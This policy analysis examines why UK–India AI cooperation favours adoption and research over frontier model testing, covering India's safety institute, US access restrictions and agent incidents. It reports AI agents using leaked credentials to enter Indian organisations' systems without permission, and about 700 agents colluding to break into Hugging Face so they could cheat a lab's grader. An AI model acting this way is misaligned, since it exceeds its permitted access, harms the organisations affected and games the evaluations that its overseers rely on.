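British ministers seem to have used the New Delhi summit mainly to promote AI adoption. Before it opened, Narayan said the next phase of growth would depend less on where companies invent frontier models than on where people use AI at scale, according to Eastern Eye's *UK and India can lead global AI adoption, says Kanishka Narayan*. At the summit, he called for closer cooperation on technology and cited the two countries' shared values, NewKerala's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Seeks Deeper Tech Collaboration with India* (2026) reports.

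According to the UK government, Lammy and Sunak discussed the geopolitics of governing AI in front of guests from frontier AI companies at the British reception in Delhi. Sunak's government created the UK institute, so it may well have come up.

The summit itself did address safety. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India rejects the common view that India's summit dropped frontier risks. She points to the working group on safe and trusted AI, which Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras chaired. It produced a framework for a Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note on AI governance that 22 countries endorsed.

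Singh is right that this was substantial safety work, but a framework for sharing resources and a guidance note don't measure what any model can do. The commons could become useful for frontier testing if members contributed test tasks and software. Inspect would be an obvious contribution from Britain, but there is no public sign that Britain has made it. Singh also thinks that frontier risks have changed enough since February to make the group's work more urgent.

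### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

The IndiaAI Safety Institute would be the obvious Indian counterpart to the British institute. The plan for it was public by December 2024, when Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of India's upper house, asked the government about it. According to MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), he asked whether the institute would be an adviser and not a regulator, and how the government would select its members.

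The government announced the institute the following month as part of the IndiaAI Mission. India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser describes it as a "hub and spoke" organisation. The IndiaAI Mission would run the hub at first, and universities, research institutions and companies would join and take on projects. Their research would use Indian data and reflect the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity.

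The hub-and-spoke design suits research on many subjects in a large country, since the government can use experts where they already work. It is less convenient for testing an unreleased frontier model. The developer would want as few people as possible to have access, and each extra university would increase the risk of the model or the results leaking. The hub could avoid this problem by hosting the tests in one secure place and bringing in specialists from the spokes.

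The IndiaAI Mission chose eight responsible AI projects before it announced the institute, and these give the best picture of the work it had in mind for the institute. Parliament of India lists their themes. Business Standard's *Govt to set up data & AI labs* adds that IIT Jodhpur has the machine unlearning project and IIT Roorkee has the synthetic data project. The judgements in the last column of the table are based only on the themes.

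| Theme | What such work usually involves | Use in frontier testing |
|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning | Making a trained model lose particular information | Indirect: testers could check whether dangerous knowledge is really gone |
| Synthetic data | Creating artificial records that resemble real ones | Small |
| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair treatment of groups | Small |
| Ethical AI frameworks | Writing principles and guidance | Small |
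| Privacy-enhancing tools | Using data without exposing the people in it | Small |
| Explainable AI | Showing why a system gave a certain result | Indirect: it may help explain a model's behaviour in a test |
| AI governance testing | Checking systems against rules | Some shared methods |
| Algorithm auditing | Examining how a system treats different cases | Some shared methods |

In a second round, the mission chose five more projects from over 400 proposals. They include detecting deepfakes, auditing bias and testing the security of generative AI, according to AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*. Of the 13 projects, the security testing is closest to what the British institute does. Security testers usually try to make a model leak data or ignore its safeguards, as frontier testers do. It is unclear which models the Indian team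 will test, or whether it will look for dangerous abilities.

In July 2025, half a year after the institute was announced, Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* reported that the government had issued an "expression of interest" to set it up, inviting organisations to put themselves forward. The report listed machine unlearning, auditing tools and bias mitigation as the institute's research subjects. The searches found no director, staff number, budget or final list of members.

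There is also no sign that AI developers give the Indian institute models before release. If its researchers can test only public models, people in India could already be using a model by the time the researchers find a problem.

### Why a newspaper still called for an institute

On 1 October 2026, twenty months after the government's announcement, the Hindustan Times published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). The headline looks like a mistake at first.

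This is probably because the article defines safety institutes as organisations that test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring it. The British institute clearly does this, but the Indian one, as far as the public record shows, is a network of research projects mostly about fairness, privacy and auditing. India could therefore have a safety institute in name but not in the article's sense. The institute may also have done too little in public for people outside the field to notice it.

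The article also warns that if India waits, other countries will decide what AI safety means for the developing world. This is a good argument for having Indian testers, even if British and American testers do excellent work. A team in London might not think to check whether a model will write a convincing rumour in Marathi that sets one religious community against another.

Other Indian experts made a similar point about rules in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026), published three days later. They called for rules specific to India on deepfakes, cyberattacks and other AI risks. On this view, India might welcome British testing methods, but Indian institutions would want to choose which risks to test for and write many of the tests.

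### AI agents in Indian systems

The case for testing capacity became much stronger that month, when the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency for cyber incidents, disclosed that AI agents had entered the live systems of Indian organisations without permission. CERT-In had learned this from AI developers, several of which had come forward voluntarily. Their models had gone beyond their assigned tasks while doing research and evaluation work on the internet.

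In their newspaper article *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force* (2026), Ravindran and Jayat Joshi write that the agents found login details that people had left exposed in application settings and code repositories, and used cloud accounts with overly generous permissions. The agents then read business records, some of them personal or confidential. In separate operations, agents found the same exposed details again and reused them.

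This took no advanced hacking, because a careless employee had left a way in. None of the organisations seems to have noticed the intrusion, and in every case the developer discovered it when reviewing its own records. CERT-In did not name the developers, the models or the victims, or explain what happened to the data.

In November, Goswamy (2026) wrote in *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace* that India had disclosed its first cyber incident carried out by an AI agent rather than a human. This probably refers to the same disclosures, although CERT-In described several cases. Goswamy, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, treats the response as an early test of whether New Delhi and Washington can manage frontier AI risk together.

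Frontier testing could have helped with part of this problem. Testers could leave a fake password in a practice network, give an agent an unrelated job and count how often it used the password without permission. If it did so in 30 of 100 runs, they could warn the developer before the agent worked on the open internet. An Indian institute with that result could also tell banks and hospitals what to look for.

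But the organisations had quicker remedies than better testing of models. They could have removed the exposed login details, limited what each account could do and watched for unusual logins. These measures also work against human thieves, and India can take them without access to any frontier model.

The incidents also show that testing itself can be dangerous, since some of the agents escaped their limits during evaluations. CERT-In has asked developers, research laboratories and evaluation agencies to isolate such work from the network. An Indian institute testing frontier agents would need this isolation from the first day, and the British institute could offer practical experience and free software for this.

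Ravindran and Joshi conclude more broadly that if only the companies that build AI agents can record what those agents do, India depends on the companies' good faith to detect and report incidents. They had already called for independent checks, tiered access rules and mandatory incident reporting in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, published in September 2026. Ravindran's department might benefit if the government paid for more evaluation work, but the argument is strong. The developers disclosed these cases, but nobody outside the companies can know how many others there were.

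Mandatory reporting would probably be the fastest of their proposals to introduce. It needs a law or an order, and an existing agency, CERT-In, could receive the reports. A frontier testing team would take longer because the government would have to hire scarce specialists and persuade developers to cooperate.

India has some capacity of its own against AI-enabled attacks. CERT-In's investigators found a separate criminal campaign in which attackers used publicly available AI hacking tools to cut the time between the first break-in and the final damage from days to a few hours. CERT-In also published an advisory on cyber risks from frontier AI on 26 April 2026, months before the agent incidents became public.

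### Access to American models

In 2026 Indian officials also had reason to worry that they might lose access to frontier models. In June the United States imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required the company to restrict access by foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended access altogether. Less than two weeks later it restored access for more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions, as Lalitagauri Kulkarni recounts in Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026).

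Seth (2026) reports in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* that, according to India, Washington then promised that India's access to AI would continue. (Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that want to strengthen AI supply chains.) The promise matters to Indian companies that have built products on American models. It would also help Indian testers, who could otherwise lose a model halfway through a study, though continued access to a product is much less than access before its release.

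Kulkarni concludes from the episode that India should be able to assess frontier models and decide when they are safe enough for Indian conditions. She cites the British institute as an example of independent evaluation before release. She also notes that the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had identified AI as a new kind of operational risk. Banks need to know how a model fails and plan for it becoming unavailable.

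By late September the discussion had moved to whether India needed binding rules. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported a renewed debate over stronger oversight, independent testing and tougher safeguards for frontier systems. On 8 October Ashwini Vaishnaw, the MeitY minister, announced that a consultation paper on AI would come out within a month.

The consultation paper missed that deadline. On 6 December, about four weeks later, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed developments in advanced models. The newspaper linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

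The ministry's reason is believable, since a paper drafted in October could easily look out of date by December. But models will probably keep changing faster than ministries can write papers about them. A standing team of testers could at least tell officials which developments matter, as the British institute does in London.

### Narayan in Delhi, December 2026

Narayan said Britain and India could do "a lot more together" on AI security on 3 December 2026, on the sidelines of the Global Technology Summit in Delhi. He had already listed semiconductors and AI adoption as areas of joint work. On security, he told the Indian news agency ANI that Britain had "led the way" and that India had "deep interests in it as well", and he cited the trust between the two countries, according to Webindia123.

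The remark doesn't show how much the two countries were already doing together, because ministers on foreign visits nearly always want to do more, even where cooperation is close. He also didn't rank the three subjects, so it may mean nothing that security came third.

His examples are more informative. On adoption, he cited the new accelerator and particular sectors. On semiconductors, he named British research strengths and an Indian government programme. On AI security, he gave no example of joint work, such as a joint test or an agreement between the institutes. A minister promoting the partnership would probably have mentioned one if it existed and was public. The two countries had therefore probably either done little together on AI security by then or kept their work confidential.

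In February, Narayan's reported remarks on India were mostly about adoption and shared values, but by December he was naming AI security as a separate area for cooperation. India had learned of the agent intrusions in between, which gave both sides a practical reason to discuss AI security.

Narayan's concrete ideas for the future were about standards and encryption. He said Britain wanted to bring the G20 countries together to set technical standards that enforce guardrails on AI, drawing on India's experience of leading the group. This could eventually involve the British institute, which works on measuring how well models resist misuse. A standard that requires such resistance is of little use until people agree on how to measure it. But Britain and India could negotiate a standard for years without testing a model together.

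Narayan also mentioned post-quantum cryptography, encryption that should withstand future quantum computers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had accelerated its programme for switching to it, and he saw this as a shared interest for future work with India. The switch is useful for security but does not require evaluating any AI model.

Nothing in the official announcement of the visit suggests that an institute agreement was imminent. The Cabinet Office expected Narayan to meet Indian ministers, company leaders and investors in Mumbai and Delhi and to speak at the summit. It presented safe and responsible AI mainly as using AI well in business, and did not mention the AI Security Institute, which it now runs.

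The summit would have been a suitable place to announce an agreement, since India's foreign ministry co-hosted it. It ran from 2 to 4 December, according to Carnegie India's *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026). Indian foreign minister Jaishankar said at the summit that AI would reshape the global order and make national capabilities and trusted partnerships crucial, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026). An agreement with the British institute would fit his description of trusted partnerships, but so would one with an American body.

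A search of news from 3 December onward found no report of an AI security agreement, at the summit or elsewhere on the visit. Narayan's five-day trip was due to end around 7 December, and governments sometimes publish the results of such visits later.

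## Why has the cooperation centred on research and adoption rather than frontier testing?

Neither government seems to have explained this publicly, so any explanation is an inference from dates and documents. When officials wrote the TSI's AI commitments in 2024, India had no testing body for the British institute to work with. By the time India announced one, both governments wanted the partnership to produce growth, and trade bodies were pressing them to go further. The two countries' different priorities on AI also made a focus on research and adoption more likely. The TSI's design probably mattered least, because it left the governments free to add testing later.

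### Frontier risk in Britain, access in India

Britain called the 2023 Bletchley summit to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models. When India hosted its own summit in February 2026, it gave much more attention to who can use AI. One working group of more than 30 countries looked at how countries with little computing power, data or access to models could get more, according to a Carnegie Endowment podcast. Singh, in the essay collection *For People, Planet, and Progress*, counts the Global AI Impact Commons among the summit's flagship results. The platform is meant to help countries copy and scale up uses of AI that have worked elsewhere.

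These priorities suit India's position. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) say that India isn't yet pushing the frontier of AI, so wider adoption and its consequences are a more immediate concern.

Public opinion in the two countries may differ too. Lewis (2026), in *India can help Britain get ahead on AI*, cites a YouGov finding that 46% of Indians think there is enough AI regulation, compared with 8% of Britons. But YouGov's report was about AI in the media, so the figures are a poor guide to what people think about dangerous models.

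Different priorities probably explain why India didn't press for frontier testing in 2024. They are a less convincing explanation for 2026, because by then senior figures in India were worried about frontier AI. Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman warned that it could enable cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation (Chatterjee 2026, *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*). India's cyber agency had already published an advisory on frontier AI that April. *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran 2026) also defends the summit's record on frontier risks, though Ravindran co-chaired its safety group and was partly defending his own work.

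British priorities don't fully fit this explanation either. In May 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government was making AI development responsible through the AI Security Institute, a wider AI assurance industry, and regulation of AI where people use it (Westminster Brief). Britain was promoting both testing and assurance at home, but its best-documented work with India includes assurance but not testing.

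### India's other route to frontier models

India sought closer dealings over frontier models in 2026, but mostly with Americans. In June, after the US restricted two of Anthropic's models, MeitY's top official, S. Krishnan, asked the US government for protection against sudden loss of access. According to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), he said India could build models such as Claude into its digital infrastructure only if access to them was reliable.

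Jaishankar met Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, in Delhi on 3 December, the same day Narayan spoke there about AI security. They discussed possible technology collaborations and trusted partnerships, according to Hindustan Times' *Jaishankar meets Anthropic's Tino Cuéllar in Delhi; discusses trusted tech partnerships* (2026).

If India's main worry is losing access to a model, it would naturally turn to Washington and the developers. Britain can offer testing methods and experienced staff, but it doesn't control American models. This may help explain why India's new concern in 2026 did not quickly lead to an agreement with London. It can't explain the choices made in 2024, two years before the restrictions. India could also have sought access from Washington and testing skills from London at the same time.

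### Only Britain had a testing body

The dates fit this explanation well for 2024. The British institute was about eight months old when the governments launched the TSI. Less than a month earlier, Amlan Mohanty and Tejas Bharadwaj had published a paper for the Carnegie Endowment on the case for an Indian safety institute. Two months after the launch, another Carnegie essay offered "loose thoughts" on what such an institute might look like if the Indian government were to seriously consider one. India announced its institute in January 2025, six months after the launch.

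British officials writing the July 2024 text could therefore have named their own institute but had no Indian equivalent to name alongside it. A promise of joint testing would have raised practical questions, such as who in India would receive a model's test results and keep them secret, whereas universities could start on bias research straight away.

However, Britain signed its agreement with Australia in May 2026, before the Australian institute was ready and sixteen months after India had announced its own. Britain could therefore have signed a similar agreement with India even if the Indian institute was also unfinished.

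One possible reply is that the Indian institute, a network of research projects mostly on fairness, privacy and auditing, may have had little use for British help with frontier tests. Australia also has a much older intelligence relationship with Britain than India does, which would make it easier to share sensitive findings. Both points are plausible, but they mean that the explanation depends on India's choices and British trust, and that the date when India founded its institute is not enough.

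### Did the TSI's design keep testing out?

The TSI's AI commitments went to a dialogue between two ministries, and much of the practical work went to universities. The founding text gave the British institute no role. Once officials had a list of research projects to deliver, they had little reason to add frontier testing, which was a difficult new subject, and nobody at the six-monthly reviews had to explain why it was missing.

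But the ministry-level dialogue was a reasonable place to discuss testing. DSIT, which ran the British institute until July 2026, represented the UK, and MeitY, whose IndiaAI Mission would run the hub of the Indian institute, represented India. A single meeting could have brought the two institutes together.

The TSI's leadership should also have made testing easier to add. National security advisers choose its priorities, and they deal with cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are among the British institute's main subjects. Chaudhuri and colleagues saw the advisers' involvement as a way to overcome administrative friction and attempt ambitious projects. However, the advisers who held the April 2026 talks, named in The Pioneer's *India-UK tech pact to secure supply chains* as Powell and Doval, put business engagement and growth first.

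Britain and India may have understood "security" in the TSI's name mainly as dependable supplies. They don't want to rely on one country for minerals, chips or telecoms equipment, and Nachiappan and Tanwar thought worry about China motivated the whole arrangement. Testing a model for dangerous abilities does little to reduce that reliance.

Britain could also arrange testing through a separate agreement. Its agreements with the United States, Singapore and Australia deal specifically with AI safety or security, so officials may never have considered a broad technology initiative the right place for such work. The omission of testing from the TSI text is therefore weaker evidence that either side rejected it than the lack of any known separate agreement with India.

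### The pull of business

The TSI became more commercial over time. It focused on research and bias in 2024, then on growth and adoption under Vision 2035, and then on business-first priorities in April 2026.

In the parliamentary debate that April, Narayan said the TSI was "not just about geopolitical security" but about spreading opportunity across Britain. According to Westminster Brief, he told MPs that Indian investment had created over 1,800 British jobs and that £1.3 billion more had followed Starmer's visit to Mumbai. His AI examples included Linkfields, a Hyderabad company investing £10 million in four British cities, and Mastek, which was opening an AI centre in London.

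Aldridge, an MP, raised testing in the debate, saying it was "vital" to have a democratic partner with whom Britain could exchange expertise on safety and bias testing. He also praised the TSI for covering governance as well as innovation. In reply, Narayan talked about the joint centre's projects and the safe adoption of AI. He did not mention the AI Security Institute or describe any joint work on testing, although Aldridge had given him an easy opening to do so.

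Ministers already talked about the TSI this way in 2025. That August, an MP cited the government's new National Security Strategy and asked what progress the government had made in "unlocking investment" through the TSI. Trade minister Chris Bryant replied that the initiative was meant to drive growth and strengthen national security, according to Parallel Parliament.

Industry was also involved early. techUK, whose members include British technology companies, wrote in July 2024 that it had been a "key player" in the first two UK–India Responsible AI Working Groups. Companies therefore already had a forum for discussing responsible AI with officials, but there is no known UK–India equivalent for frontier testing.

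Commercial interest explains the move towards adoption better than it explains the original 2024 commitments. A year after the launch, industry was complaining that the TSI focused too much on research and too little on products, which suggests that companies did not write those commitments.

Wanting growth also doesn't rule out testing. Britain has wanted trade with Australia and Singapore too, and it signed safety agreements with both. A government that hopes to sell AI assurance abroad might even welcome a partner that takes testing seriously. Commercial pressure probably affected which meetings ministers made time for and which projects were announced, even if nobody opposed testing.

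### What analysts proposed

Three groups of writers outside government commented on the TSI in its first year, and none proposed a role for the British institute.

Nachiappan and Tanwar wrote the earliest commentary, a two-page brief from August 2024 that is mostly assessment. They worked at the Institute of South Asian Studies, an autonomous research institute at the National University of Singapore, and had no obvious stake in British or Indian projects. They thought British AI research could help India's own plans, and listed this among the TSI's possible early gains. They expected small collaborations to build on one another over many years. On that view, starting with universities made sense, and it was too soon to judge the results.

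In May 2025, Chaudhuri and his three colleagues at Carnegie India went further. They wanted a few "moonshot" projects to give the TSI the strategic purpose they found missing. The examples they relayed were gene editing inside the body and chips made from graphene or other materials a few atoms thick. They had close links with India's foreign ministry, and the people they consulted included companies, investors and research funders, who might benefit from a bigger programme.

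Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote separate sections on biotechnology, quantum, telecoms and semiconductors, but not on AI. They mostly treated AI as a source of demand for better chips, and suggested that Britain and India could build computing infrastructure together. One of the four, Tejas Bharadwaj, had co-written the paper on an Indian safety institute the year before, so the omission wasn't due to ignorance of such institutes. The group may have thought testing belonged elsewhere, or that the Indian institute was too new to build on.

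One of their proposals was to connect India's national programmes, including the IndiaAI Mission, more firmly to the TSI. This could have helped testing indirectly, because the mission runs the hub of the IndiaAI Safety Institute and a closer connection might have brought the institute into the partnership. They did not make this argument.

The third group had the most direct commercial interest. *Securing the Future* (2025), which techUK wrote with the Confederation of Indian Industry, followed techUK's first delegation of members to India and four months of feedback from both bodies' members. techUK says its chief executive called the partnership critical to those members. Many of the main recommendations, such as easier visas for Indian graduates, fewer export licences and more public money for products close to market, would directly help companies.

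The two trade bodies also made the most detailed AI proposals. They wanted the future joint centre to develop common approaches to governance and assurance, so that a company could show regulators in both countries that its system was reliable. They also asked for joint PhDs and the bias platform the governments had promised in 2024.

The table shows what has happened to the proposals most relevant to AI.

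| Proposal | Made by | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Regular high-level talks on export controls | Chaudhuri and colleagues | Vision 2035 promised similar talks two months later |
| A start-up network with funded challenges and a yearly summit | Chaudhuri and colleagues | InnoXchange, the exchange programme of October 2025, covers a small part of this |
| Closer links between the IndiaAI Mission and the TSI | Chaudhuri and colleagues | Unknown |
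| Events to match small technology firms with large companies in the other country | techUK | The AI Adoption Accelerator of December 2026 does something similar for British firms |
| Joint hackathons | techUK | The Youth Hackathon is due to take applications in 2027 |
| A common approach to AI assurance | techUK | No published result found |
| Joint PhDs and research fellowships in AI | techUK | Unknown |
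| A formal industry dialogue at each six-monthly review | techUK | Unknown, though the advisers made business engagement a priority in April 2026 |

The governments seem to have taken up the commercial proposals most readily, though this doesn't prove that the trade bodies persuaded them. Innovate UK was already asking British firms to solve problems set by Indian companies when the trade bodies wrote, and the accelerator may have grown out of that work. Pilots and hackathons are also cheaper and quicker to arrange than a common system of AI assurance.

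### The case for putting adoption first

There is a good argument that Britain and India chose the right focus. In *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, Aneja (2026) argues that India's opportunity lies in making AI useful to ordinary people rather than competing to build the most advanced model. Aneja also wants adoption to come with independent evaluation of AI's effects and a strategy for depending on foreign suppliers.

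The two countries have complementary strengths for such work. Lewis, writing in the business newspaper City AM, points to Britain's research and to India's engineers and experience of using technology at scale. In December 2026, Narayan described the countries' plans for adoption and gave public services as his Indian example, according to Webindia123. If an AI system wrongly rejected 1% of applications to a welfare scheme with 10 million applicants, 100,000 people could lose support. Testing the underlying model in London would probably not reveal that error, because it might come from local records or the way an office uses the system.

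A second frontier testing team might also repeat work that others have done. Suppose British testers find 80% of a model's serious flaws. An Indian team that independently finds 80% would catch four-fifths of the flaws the British team missed, for a total of 96%. But if both teams run the same tests in English, they will miss many of the same flaws, and the total could stay close to 80%. India might then gain more by asking Britain for its findings and spending the money for a second team on checking the AI used in Indian hospitals and banks.

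This is a strong argument against an Indian copy of the British institute, but a much weaker one against a small team that tests what British testers are likely to miss, such as how models behave in Indian languages.

The trade bodies were cautious about frontier risks for a different reason. techUK and its Indian partner wanted AI governance to concentrate on "demonstrated and systemic" harms, and to give responsibility for each risk to whoever can best manage it. This would stop regulators from burdening companies over dangers that may never appear. Frontier testers, however, look for dangerous abilities before anyone has used them, because the first demonstration of a cyberattack or a pathogen could itself be a disaster.

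### The case that testing is urgent

That objection grew stronger in 2026, when AI agents entered the systems of Indian organisations without permission. Harm from advanced models was no longer hypothetical in India, so even someone who accepts the trade bodies' 2025 rule could now argue that these models deserve attention.

Ravindran and Joshi based their own case on an earlier incident at a leading AI lab. During an evaluation with nearly 900 security puzzles, about 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Over around five days, some 700 of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. The purpose of the break-in was to learn how the lab's automated grader worked so that the agents could cheat it more convincingly. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, and the lab took about two months to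 fully establish what had happened.

Ravindran and Joshi conclude that India has thoughtful guidelines but lacks experts whose daily job is to "independently measure, monitor and inspect". India doesn't build frontier models, but this gives it little protection, because its universities and companies use services such as Hugging Face and can be harmed when an agent escapes.

The incident supports outside inspection more clearly than it supports a new testing laboratory. The agents escaped during the lab's own evaluation, so an Indian team testing the finished model would have started too late to prevent the escape. Faster reporting and better isolation would have helped more. Still, officials need people who understand these systems to write sensible reporting rules and judge what companies tell them, and testing models is one of the best ways to train such people.

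Adoption also increases the need for testing. An Indian bank that gives an agent access to its payments has more to lose if the underlying model behaves badly, and the bank's own assurance tests may not check whether the agent tries to use other companies' passwords. More Indian institutions will face this risk as the adoption programmes succeed. That is a good reason to add some frontier testing to the partnership now, beginning with public models and a few Indian specialists, while the research and pilots continue.
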